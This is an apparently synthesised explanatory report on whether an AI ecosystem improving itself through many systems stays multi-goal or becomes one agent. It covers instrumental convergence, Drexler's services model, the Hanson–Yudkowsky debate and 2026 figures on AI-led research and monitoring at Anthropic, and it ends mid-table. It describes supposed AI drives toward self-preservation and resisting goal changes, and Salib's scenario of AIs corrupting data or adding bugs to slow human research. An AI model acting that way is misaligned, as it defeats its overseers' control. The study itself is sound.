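# Can a self-improving system with many goals avoid becoming a single agent?

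## The question and the ideas it rests on

Recursive improvement is a process in which better AI helps make still better AI. Writers on the future of AI have pictured it in two ways.

In the older picture, a single AI system has a goal and rewrites its own software because a more capable version of itself would be more likely to reach that goal. The new version then does the same, with more skill. In the other picture, one company sells a system that designs chips, another sells one that writes and tests code, and a university group publishes a better training method. Each uses what the others produce, so capability rises across the whole industry, perhaps very fast, without any system rewriting itself. The people and systems in the industry have different goals, and some are competitors. The engineer Eric Drexler based his account of advanced AI on this second picture in *Reframing Superintelligence*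 (2019). In his account, AI services do the work that others had assigned to a self-improving agent. An AI service is a system that performs a bounded task for a client, with bounded time and resources.

This report calls such a collection of AI systems, firms and people an ecosystem, and each of them a member. The dispute is over whether an ecosystem can keep improving without becoming one agent with one goal. That might happen if its members bargained their way to a common plan, merged, all came to run on copies of the same model, or fell under the control of the strongest member. The answer matters because the people who worked out the best-known reasons for fearing advanced AI mostly had a single agent in mind.

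### Agents, goals and utility functions

An agent is a system whose behaviour an observer can predict well by assuming that it picks actions to bring about some goal. A strong chess program is an agent because a weaker player who assumes that it picks moves to win can predict the winner with some confidence, even without being able to predict its next move. An agent need not be conscious, have any particular internal machinery, or consist of a single body or program. A group whose joint behaviour fits the definition is therefore also an agent, called a group agent, though it is hard to say exactly when a group fits.

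A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means to something else. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, illustrates the difference with air travel. Passengers buy tickets to get somewhere, and they need not enjoy buying them.

Most agents care about more than one thing. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) imagines a chess robot whose owner would also like it to play checkers. Before each action, the robot has to weigh one game against the other. Economists handle such cases with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A single goal can therefore be complex. A robot that uses one utility function to weigh chess against checkers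 has one goal in the sense that matters, because one ranking governs everything it does. An ecosystem has many goals if no common ranking governs what its members do together.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s when such numbers can describe an agent's choices. Their theorem concerns choices between gambles with known probabilities, and it has four conditions:

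- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a gamble with some chance of A, and otherwise C, to the same gamble with B in A's place.

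An agent meets all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ.

The chess robot shows where the numbers come from. Suppose it likes chess best, then checkers, and being switched off least, and is indifferent between checkers for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of chess and a 30% chance of being off. If chess gets the number 1 and being off gets 0, then checkers must get 0.7, so the robot will turn down a certain game of checkers for an 80% chance of chess and a 20% chance of being off. The numbers 100, 70 and 0 would predict the same choices, because the scale has no natural unit or zero. For the same reason, nobody can simply add one agent's utility to another's, which is a problem when several agents try to combine their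 goals.

The theorem gives no reason to think that any particular system meets its conditions, and an ecosystem may well fail the first. If its members disagree about two outcomes and cannot settle the disagreement, the group may have incomplete preferences, meaning that it neither ranks one outcome above the other nor treats them as equally good.

Omohundro makes a stronger claim. He argues that any agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility, using its own probabilities and updating them on evidence. Otherwise, others can exploit it so that it loses resources and gets nothing it values in return. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller goes round in circles, spending time and energy without ending up better off. Competitors have an incentive to find and exploit such weaknesses, and natural selection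 also works against these weaknesses. An AI that can inspect its own code has reason to remove them before anyone finds them.

Omohundro remarks in an aside in the lecture that a whole is often irrational because its parts, each rational on its own, conflict, and he mentions that his work deals with how such collectives become rational. On that view, an ecosystem with many goals is something like an unfinished agent, and pressure from outside and inside will tend to make it a complete one. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason to think this pressure may be weak. An agent with incoherent beliefs loses money to a clever bookie, but an agent that never expects to meet one, or that declines to bet, loses little and saves some effort. Bostrom's point about beliefs also applies to preferences, since an agent with circular preferences loses something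 only if it meets the trades that take it round the circle.

### Instrumental convergence

The thesis of instrumental convergence is that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek many of the same means. Omohundro (2007) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". They will try to improve themselves, keep their utility functions as they are, avoid harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) condenses the argument for self-protection into the example of a chess robot, which should try to stay on because its goal is to play good chess and it plays none when it is off.

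Bostrom's more careful version of the thesis is that some means raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology, and resources. He has reservations about the word "drive", since people file tax returns without feeling a drive to do so. They file because not filing would interfere with their other goals.

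One of his examples is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. Pi has no last decimal, so the machine could always use more matter and energy to calculate more digits. People are a threat to it because they might switch it off, and their bodies are also matter it could use. It may cooperate with them while that yields the most digits, but it would stop once it expected more digits from destroying them. A limited goal does not obviously prevent this. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then spend unlimited resources checking the count, if checking did not sacrifice anything it cared about.

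This argument depends largely on the machine having a single goal. The machine treats everything outside that goal as a means or an obstacle, and it has no second goal to restrain it when pursuing the first harms everyone else. Outsiders cannot easily add a second goal later. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a post on Omohundro's website, returns to the chess robot and points out that the robot would resist anyone who tried to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

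There are exceptions, some of which arise only when other agents are present. According to the same post, a system that had become very poor might accept payment to change its goals, for instance to promote a marketer's products. Bostrom adds that an agent may lose good deals if partners cannot trust it, so it may have reason to make keeping its promises a final goal and let others verify the change. Final goals may therefore be less fixed in an ecosystem of agents than in a machine that is the only agent.

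The thesis also has limits that its defenders acknowledge. Arbital stresses that it concerns most goals by default, not all goals. For the thesis to apply to a strategy, the strategy must also beat the alternatives, not just help. Trading with people and respecting their property would get a paperclip maximiser more paperclips than doing nothing, but Arbital estimates that an "initially unopposed" superintelligence could make 10⁵⁵ of them by absorbing all the matter within reach, and no law-abiding plan looks likely to come close. That comparison depends on the superintelligence being unopposed, whereas members of an ecosystem have opponents from the start. Whether the thesis applies to the ecosystem as a whole is a separate question.

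### One goal, one decision-maker, one dominant member

People who ask whether an ecosystem is "really one agent" may be asking whether it has one goal, whether it has one decision-maker, or whether one member has power over the rest. These questions can have different answers for the same ecosystem.

A child goes missing at sea one night near an island with ninety fishing boats. That night all the crews share one goal, but there are still ninety decision-makers and no dominant member, because each skipper chooses a course alone and nobody can give anybody orders.

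Now suppose that an assembly of the skippers, with one vote each, decides where every boat fishes and how to spend the common fund. The island then has one decision-maker, though no skipper has power over the others. The assembly need not have one goal. Of ninety skippers, thirty might want a lighthouse most, then an ice house, then a slipway. Another thirty might want the ice house most, then the slipway, then the lighthouse, and the last thirty the slipway, then the lighthouse, then the ice house. Majorities of sixty then prefer the lighthouse to the ice house, the ice house to the slipway, and the slipway to the lighthouse. These majority preferences form a cycle, like those of Omohundro's traveller, so no utility function fits them.

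Or suppose there is no assembly, and one family owns the only harbour. The family could ruin any crew by shutting it out, but it collects its fee and otherwise leaves the boats alone. It has power over every other member, but the crews keep their own aims and make their own plans.

Discussions of AI often treat these questions as one, partly because the answer to all of them is yes in the standard example. Bostrom's superintelligent singleton is an agent that has a final goal and faces no serious rival, so it can set policy for the whole world. In general, though, a singleton is only a single decision-maker at the top level of the world, with no rival able to stop it. One of Bostrom's examples is a world government that avoids certain technologies because they might make rebellion easier. The people under such a government do not all want the same thing, or it would have no reason to worry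 about rebellion.

The distinction affects what counts as evidence. Instrumental convergence is a thesis about what follows from having a goal, so it is relevant first to whether the ecosystem has one, while antitrust law and a balance of power are relevant to dominance. In an industry of a thousand equally strong firms, no firm would be dominant, but the industry could still behave as one agent if every firm relied on systems with the same aims.

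### The intelligence explosion and the 2008 debate

The British mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good reasoned that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. This reasoning leaves open whether the explosion would take place inside one system or across many.

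In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over this in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI very rapidly improving its own capabilities.

Hanson began with the observation that people use some tools to improve others, and that this aid can run in cycles. He then imagined a company, UberTool, that finds an especially good set of mutually aiding tools and keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. An investor would need some reason to think this had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who planned in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and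 video conferencing, but by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson explained that tools need thousands of small insights besides the few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. *Economics Of The Singularity*, which Hanson wrote for IEEE Spectrum in the same year as he described UberTool, concludes more generally that systems with many interacting parts tend to improve smoothly, and that the world economy should improve most smoothly of all.

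Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to be a fair test, since the tools never improved the brains using them. On 3 December he summarised the future he took Hanson to expect, warning that he might have it wrong. In that future, a large and diverse population of AIs, each competent in its own field, would trade knowledge and skills. Growth would resemble compound interest at a faster rate, and the gains would spread through a world economy. Yudkowsky had two main objections. The first was that human abilities depend on many specialised parts of the brain that pass information to one another, so a system with human-like skill at biology research and nothing else would be as odd as an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. The second was that AI programs of different designs could not trade what they had learned. Nobody sold learned content that a programmer could plug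 into a new system, so each system's improvements would stay within that system and compound there.

The first objection still holds up fairly well, since the most capable systems today are general ones. The second described the field in 2008, but developers now start from one trained model, called a base model, and make many running copies and specialised versions of it for all sorts of work. Yudkowsky had allowed an exception for systems that the same programmers build on the same architecture, and that exception is now ordinary practice. This weakens his case for growth inside a single system. It also creates another way for a group of systems to become unified, since members that share a base model may also share aims.

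In his main reply, on 10 December, Hanson estimated that a system would need some sixty doublings of its capability to go from unimportant to stronger than the rest of the world in about a week. He argued that economies are full of loops in which two factors speed each other up, and that these usually add up to steady exponential growth. An explosion in one place would need a loop much stronger than everything that dampens it. Yudkowsky disputed the figures. He expected that it would take some years of work to bring an AI to the critical point, and he wrote that an explosion lasting two years would support his argument as well as one lasting a week. Hanson answered that if the AI was visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it.

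Yudkowsky also denied that spreading growth over many systems would make people safe. He argued that biological brains cannot incorporate improvements in AI software, so in an economy of fast artificial minds, humans would resemble a country that cannot receive investment or adopt new technology. If that is right, an ecosystem could keep its many goals forever and still leave people behind.

Bostrom's 2012 paper gives the contrast its later form, between a singleton and a world of several comparable powers, which he went on to call multipolar. His argument for unlimited expansion is about the singleton. Among agents of similar strength, a latecomer may find that others have already taken everything within reach. Even a superintelligence that only suspects it has rivals must consider how they would respond. Bostrom wrote that such strategic considerations might qualify his examples in important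 ways that nobody yet fully understood.

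## How an AI industry can improve itself without a self-improving agent

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not need any machine to design a better version of itself, and Drexler based his 2019 report on that point. He argued that automating ordinary research and development is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and that an agent rewriting its own code has no natural role in that process.

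### Drexler's account, step by step

The account starts from how people already make AI systems. A laboratory that wants a better model has to collect data, design the model, write the training code, run the training, test the result and find out why some runs failed. People with different skills do these jobs, sometimes in different firms, and they mostly pass each other finished products, such as datasets, programs or test scores. The tasks are loosely coupled, which means that someone can change how one is done without having to change the others. An engineer who speeds up the training code doesn't need to know what the company wants the model for.

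Developers can therefore automate the tasks one at a time. A system that searches for faster code needs programming skill and a way to measure speed. It has a goal only in the sense that it works towards a target, and it stops when it reaches the target or the budget runs out. Drexler argues that a collection of such systems can be generally capable, even at a superhuman level, when no single system in it is generally capable.

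AI products then help with the work of developing AI. Faster training code makes it cheaper to train the next programming system, which writes still faster training code. The speed of this loop depends heavily on the work that remains unautomated. If AI makes a fraction a of the work s times faster and leaves the rest as it was, the whole becomes 1/((1 − a) + a/s) times faster. This is Amdahl's law. Speeding up 90% of the work tenfold makes the whole about five times faster. Even if that 90% took no time at all, the whole would be only ten times faster. Human checking could easily be the slow part. Drexler thinks it need not be, because people can guide and monitor basic research from outside its central loop, though he regards systems that act in the wider world as a harder case.

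Nothing in this process modifies itself. The programming system stays the same until its developers replace it. Drexler separates competence at a task from the process of acquiring it. Present-day models fit this distinction fairly well, since they do most of their learning in training and then work with the parameters (numbers) that training has fixed. Peter McCluskey, one of the report's early reviewers, compared the idea with Drexler's earlier work on nanotechnology, in which Drexler replaced tiny robots that copy themselves with factories that make tiny machines. Drexler's account of AI similarly keeps recursive improvement but doesn't require any system to improve itself.

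The components also don't need goals beyond their tasks. If a system's objective is limited in time and scope and penalises resource use, acquiring more computers than the job requires counts as a failure under that objective. Drexler infers that strong optimisation can make a system's behaviour narrower. In his picture, agents still exist as products that a client can order, like the planning system in a self-driving car.

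Drexler also argues that self-improving agents would probably appear in a world that already had superintelligent services. Before an agent could make itself superintelligent, it would have to be very good at AI research, and its developers could use that skill to improve everything else they made. Buyers would then have little reason to want self-improving agents, because services could do the same work while letting people inspect what passes between components and set competing systems to criticise one another's proposals. The argument assumes that developers can use the research skill without bringing in the agent's goals, which may not hold if they first find the skill in an agent whose work they cannot trust. Drexler concedes that services reduce the problem of controlling advanced AI without solving it, and that they would make dangerous agents easier to build.

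### The case for integrated agents

Drexler's critics doubted that services would stay ahead of a single agent. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, quoted in Robin Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), expected services to come first, because structured systems tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But in computer vision and language, systems trained end to end, as one piece from raw input to final output, had later beaten systems that engineers assembled from separate stages. Shah expected a single agent to overtake services at most tasks in the same way, once anyone could build one.

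Some tasks are hard to divide into independent parts. In AI research, the choice of chips affects which model designs are worth trying, the design affects how much data the model needs, and a shortage of data may force a change of design. Somebody has to consider all of these together. McCluskey raised the example of curing cancer. Drexler wants people to break the problem into narrower goals, with a great deal of AI help, and to check that each goal is compatible with human welfare. McCluskey guessed that the checking might delay a cure by hours or by months compared with using a unified agent. He found this unsettling because such a delay comes close to being a real incentive to use the agent.

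Another critic whom Hanson quotes argued that separate services would duplicate each other's abilities. A service that diagnoses failed training runs and a service that designs experiments both have to read code, understand statistics and know a good deal about the world. When many services need the same abilities, it is more efficient to put those abilities in one system. The same critic thought that human-readable interfaces would be very uncompetitive, presumably because the most efficient signal between two parts of a system may be a long string of numbers that means nothing to a person. The interfaces that make Drexler's services safer would then put their developers at a disadvantage against less careful competitors. Making the services weaker does not help much, because although weaker services are easier to make safe individually, they are harder to combine into something that can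 compete with an agent.

The essayist Gwern Branwen had argued before Drexler's report that tools come under pressure to become agents. A tool that only makes recommendations has to wait for a person to act on them, so a firm that lets the system act will be faster. Acting also helps a system learn, since it can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run next and how long to spend on a problem. This matters especially in AI research, which consists largely of such choices. But Branwen's argument shows only that useful systems will choose their own steps towards a result. A system that designs its own experiments for a week, reports and stops is an agent while it works, and it also fits Drexler's definition of a service. Predicting a self-improving agent requires a further reason to expect the system's goals to outlast the job.

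Hanson thought the dispute was really over how "lumpy" AI services would be. A lumpy service covers so wide a set of tasks that breaking it up would waste a lot of efficiency, and it would be frightening if it had the wrong values. Economists have studied a similar question about firms for decades, called "make or buy". A firm tends to make what it must coordinate closely with its main decisions and what is hard to specify in a contract. It does better to buy everything else. On that analogy, one AI service should absorb another only where the two need constant coordination or where nobody can specify the output in advance. Hanson compared the expectation of one great unstructured AI to Marx and Engels's prediction that a few monopolies would end up running the economy. He also thought machine-learning systems had more structure than people claimed, and he expected broader systems to need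 even more.

The critics were right about breadth. After GPT-4 appeared in 2023, Drexler acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, whereas one language model could translate, summarise, write programs and answer medical questions. He thought this significantly weakened his claim that a broad agent would be harder to build than a set of services, and he now expected people to build general agents. He still thought the services model fitted well, because developers were adapting one general model to many separate roles and using language models to produce training data and feedback for other language models.

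His reply points to a limit of the comparison with firms. A firm that absorbs its suppliers brings their work under one management, but when one model absorbs the skills of many narrower systems, its developer can still run it as thousands of copies on separate jobs, with no shared memory or common instructions. The efficiency arguments of Shah and the other critics are good reasons to expect very general models, but weaker reasons to expect all their jobs to become parts of one plan.

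### AI's share of AI research in 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much AI contributes to making AI. According to its *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Infobae, reporting on a securities filing in October, put the share for September at over 90%. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. In March, the company polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its newest model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat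 lower.

Code is only part of research, so in September Anthropic published a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026). By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model graded the result on a scale proposed by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from no AI involvement through assistance, collaboration and AI-led work to full autonomy. When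 AI leads, it can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. None of the work measured had reached full autonomy, but more than 90% was at collaboration or above.

The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may overstate how sudden the underlying change was. Because most of the work is near the boundary between collaboration and leadership, a moderate improvement could move many tasks across it at once. The result is also uncertain because Claude did the grading, and a small shift in how a model interprets "led" would change the total.

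METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic from August to October 2026 with access to internal data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to a summary by the organisation Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speedup to AI, mostly through the help it gave researchers. It judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

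The two sets of figures are reasonably consistent. If the 26% of work that Claude led had taken no time, and AI had not sped up the rest, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of only about 1.35. METR's larger central estimate makes sense if AI also sped up much of the work that people still led. The comparison is rough, because the 26% is a share of tasks rather than time and research also depends on computing power. Outsiders also cannot check METR's estimates closely. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

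Some of Anthropic's results look as Drexler would have expected. With each new release, the company gives Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster while passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview managed about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The task has a fixed goal and test, and its product is useful for making the next model, but the work doesn't require a preference about what that model should be.

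In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours and cost roughly $18,000. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to models at production scale. The project was bounded and had a budget, so it counts as a service, but nobody had to divide it into narrow tasks first.

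Other results support the critics' view more clearly. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers with very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two or three days. On the most open-ended programming problems, Claude's success rate, as judged by another Claude model, reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. Because the test covered only wrong turns, it does not show that Claude has better judgement than researchers in general.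 It does suggest that skill at deciding what to try next, which critics thought would be hard to split off into a service, is improving within the same general model that writes the code.

### Is the laboratory a self-improving agent?

Anthropic says its systems increasingly help to build the next version of themselves. But "Claude" names a series of models, and a model that writes training code for its successor does not change its own parameters. The successor is trained separately and may behave differently. The laboratory therefore fits Drexler's account of AI improvement without a self-improving agent, but only in a narrow sense. An agent that built a more capable successor with the same goal, and handed its work over, would have achieved everything Omohundro expected from an agent rewriting its own code. Whether a model changes its own parameters therefore matters less than whether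 a goal passes from one model to the next and steers the research.

For now, people supply the goals. Anthropic reports that people no longer need to supply the method for many engineering problems, but that Claude is still much worse than they are at judging which goals to choose. In one of three futures the company considers, people keep setting research directions and judging results while AI does nearly everything else. Drexler's account would still describe a laboratory like that, and might even describe one in which a model also suggested the directions. If a model ranks next quarter's projects at the managers' request and the managers then choose among them, the ranking is another service. The account would no longer fit if a model chose projects over a long period to bring about some result of its own, and carried that aim from one job to the next.

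The 26% figure measures how little help Claude needs with each kind of task, not whether this is happening. Claude could reach full autonomy in all 378 of the most specific categories without pursuing a common aim across them. A model that led only a small share of the work could still use that share to promote an aim nobody had given it.

Anthropic differs from Drexler's picture most in how it checks work. Drexler expected safety to come partly from different kinds of AI systems proposing solutions and looking for flaws in one another's work. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge, and Claude models grade other Claude models' work. Anthropic found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But a reviewer protects less against errors or aims that it shares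 with the model that wrote the code.

People watch from outside the loop, as Drexler said they could, but they see very little of it directly. IT之家 reports that an automated monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. A second monitor, which examines finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Staff receive only the 50 or so with the highest priority, so the oversight depends almost entirely on how well the monitors select them.

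More of the loop also runs inside a single company than Drexler's talk of distributed systems suggests. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's report removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. In keeping such details to itself, Anthropic is more like Hanson's imaginary company UberTool than an industry whose members freely share improvements.

On balance, Anthropic in 2026 is closer to Drexler's account than to the self-improving agent, because people choose the goals and the work is split into many separate jobs. But the same general model does most of those jobs and much of the checking, so the company might not need a new kind of AI to make the laboratory more like an agent. It could do so by giving a model lasting control over the research programme.

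### Why an agent might not want a better successor

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib disputes the older assumption that an agent able to improve itself would do so. People fear advanced AI because they cannot be sure a more capable system will share their goals, and Salib argues that an AI with goals has the same reason to fear its own successor. He uses words like "fear" loosely, for systems that act as if they had such states.

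An AI whose objective is to make paperclips might train a more capable system with a copy of that objective. If the objective rewards each system for the paperclips it makes itself, the new system competes with the original for metal. Salib expects such self-referential goals to be common, because developers usually have to reward a system for what it does rather than for what happens elsewhere.

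Giving both systems the same objective does not solve the problem, because the first AI may not have learned the goal that its objective describes. Researchers saw this happen when they trained a system to open chests in a setting where keys were scarcer than chests, then moved it to one with twice as many keys as chests. It still gathered every key, most likely because it had learned to pursue keys for their own sake. The paperclip maker may likewise have learned to pursue bending metal for its own sake. If its successor discovers that casting makes more paperclips, the successor will do better by the official objective and worse by the first AI's actual goal. The first AI also cannot simply copy that goal into its successor, because the goal is spread across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read.

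Salib also considers safer methods. An AI could make exact copies of itself, but copies with self-referential goals would compete, and large groups often behave in ways none of their members intended. Faster hardware would change the AI's goals less, but obtaining it might require something as conspicuous as building a chip factory. In Omohundro's terms, the drive to improve oneself conflicts with the drive to keep one's goals, and modern training methods make this conflict hard to avoid.

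Whether an AI would act on this depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising the danger, improving AI, and giving a new system the goals it intends. Salib thinks AIs will probably acquire them in that order, because each ability seems to require most of what the previous one requires. He predicts that progress will level off at around human ability, at least if it is up to the AIs, until they learn to control their successors' goals. They might also cooperate to slow human researchers down, for instance by corrupting data or adding bugs to code.

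No such plateau has appeared at Anthropic. Salib noted that GPT-4 could already explain why one AI might be a danger to another, and two years later Claude was leading a quarter of the work on its successors while progress sped up. This does not refute his prediction, which concerns systems with their own goals and enough freedom to act on them. The rate of progress would look the same whether Claude has no goals that a successor would threaten or has such goals but is unable or unwilling to obstruct the work.

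The argument also has a gap when developers will replace the AI whatever it does. Salib treats the prospect of replacement as a further reason for an AI to obstruct research. But if obstruction is unlikely to succeed, the AI may do better to help build its successor and pass on as much of its goal as it can.

Salib's reason for an AI to hold back from self-improvement doesn't apply to a system with no lasting goal. A service that speeds up training code has finished its task when the code passes the tests, whatever the new model does later. In a footnote, Salib calls narrow systems that people use to improve AI "a serious danger" but doesn't count them as self-improvement in his sense. If he is right, a self-improving agent would improve more slowly than people had supposed, but an industry of services would not. That supports Drexler's claim that services are the more direct path, but it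 also means that the path AI development has mostly taken so far lacks one thing that might slow an intelligence explosion.

Any restraint would have to come from members of the ecosystem that have something to lose, for now mainly people and the organisations they run. Salib suggests that AI developers' situation may resemble what game theorists call a stag hunt. Each developer would be content to stop if all the others stopped, but wants to build advanced AI if anyone else is building it. Either outcome, all stopping or all building, is stable once everyone expects it. Developers could therefore keep producing more capable systems even if every one of them would prefer that they all stop.

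## When a group of systems counts as one agent

Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so showing that an AI industry maximises one can't settle whether it has become a single agent. For example, the industry perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to its exact history last year and 0 to every other history. It also maximises a function that assigns every history the same number, since every choice is then equally good. Functions like these can be constructed for a river too, and they don't help anyone predict what the industry will do next year.

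Drexler made this objection in his 2019 report, where he considers whether a system of services amounts to one utility maximiser. A system breaks the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions only if it makes choices that no single utility function could fit. A system that does nothing, is indifferent between all outcomes, or acts only once never makes such choices. Neither does a program that always translates the same sentence the same way, however much knowledge it draws on. Such a program can be highly intelligent and rational in the formal sense without having any goal beyond translating the sentence it is given.

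One remedy is to require a goal that makes the chosen action strictly better than every alternative, which rules out the function that gives everything the same number. Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* calls for a mathematical theory of agents made of other agents, and a reviewer of the post applies the stricter rule to a small example. Two players can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a fair coin, and both decide to toss. Each player counts as an agent, because tossing is the best choice for someone who expects an opponent to anticipate and exploit any fixed choice. The pair does not count as a third agent, because no goal makes tossing both coins strictly better than every alternative. Two tosses give each of the four combinations a 25% chance, so the pair's expected utility is the average of the utilities of the four combinations. An average is never higher than the largest number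 in it, so whatever goal the pair might have, some fixed combination would serve it at least as well.

If both players always choose heads, the pair passes, because its goal could be to get two heads. But two coins lying heads up on a table would also pass. The rule depends only on what the pair did, and an agent differs from a coin in what it would have done in different circumstances.

### Drexler's reasons and how they fare under coordination

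People discussing AI safety informally had often assumed that a system of rational agents must itself behave as one agent. Drexler thought the case for this was very weak, for several reasons besides the emptiness of the claim that "it maximises something". AI systems may become much better than people at coordinating, so it matters which of these reasons would still hold then.

Drexler points out that there is no standard way to add up different agents' utilities, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. If one member assigns plan X a utility of 1 and plan Y a utility of 0, while another assigns X 0 and Y 1, the totals are equal. But rescaling the second member's utilities to 0 and 100 gives Y the higher total. The members' goals therefore do not determine a goal for the group. The members can still agree on a scale, for instance by contract, and if they then act on it, the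 group has a goal, even if another scale would have been equally reasonable.

Rational agents can also all end up worse off than they need to be. Suppose two firms can each share or withhold their records of faults in AI systems, and sharing costs a firm 1 and gives the other firm 3. Each firm saves 1 by withholding, whatever the other does, so both withhold and gain nothing. If both shared, each would gain 2. Moving from withholding to sharing would therefore be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Drexler treats failures to make such improvements as a reason to doubt that a group of rational agents maximises anything. Good coordination would remove this reason, because coordinating well largely means making these improvements.

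Drexler considers a difference in structure more fundamental. Someone who deals with several agents can choose which of them to approach. A client who distrusts one system's plan can show it to a competitor, and modeling the two systems as a single entity leaves out this option. The client can still choose between the systems however closely they coordinate, but asking the competitor helps only if it has no agreement with the first system. Similarly, a customer can phone a company's sales department or its complaints department, but the company is still one agent if both give whatever answer suits the company.

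Drexler argues that designers could prevent systems from reaching understandings with one another by using fixed functions, programs that always give the same output for the same input. A fixed function cannot negotiate or adapt to another system's purpose. This is his strongest reason because it concerns whether the systems can coordinate at all, but it applies to only part of today's industry. For example, the Claude agents that studied weak supervision at Anthropic shared findings with one another as they worked.

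Drexler did not rule out group agents. He regarded the unintended emergence of agent-like behaviour as a real concern, since evolution had produced powerful agents from much simpler ones. His reasons show that an ecosystem need not be a single agent, but they don't provide a way to tell whether a particular ecosystem is one.

### Groups that reach their own conclusions

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed an influential theory of groups as agents. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) gives a version in which an agent represents how things are, represents how it would like them to be, and can act on the second in light of the first. A group meets these conditions, at least provisionally, if we can't explain its behaviour well without treating it as an agent. Economists explain firms as profit maximisers, and List remarks that a firm may fit this description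 better than any human being does. Scholars of international relations treated the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. The pedestrians on a street don't qualify, because treating them as one agent doesn't help explain their behaviour.

Cooperation is not enough either. When workers strike or villagers jointly provide a public good, List still regards the individuals as the agents. But disagreement within a group does not disqualify it. The members of a political party may fight over its direction while the party seeks office in a way that observers can predict. By this standard, Anthropic is probably a group agent, as most firms are, while the AI industry looks more like the villagers, a collection of separate agents.

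A group agent can hold views that differ from those of its members. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, explains how with a case from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour breached it. The judges' opinions are as follows:

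| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
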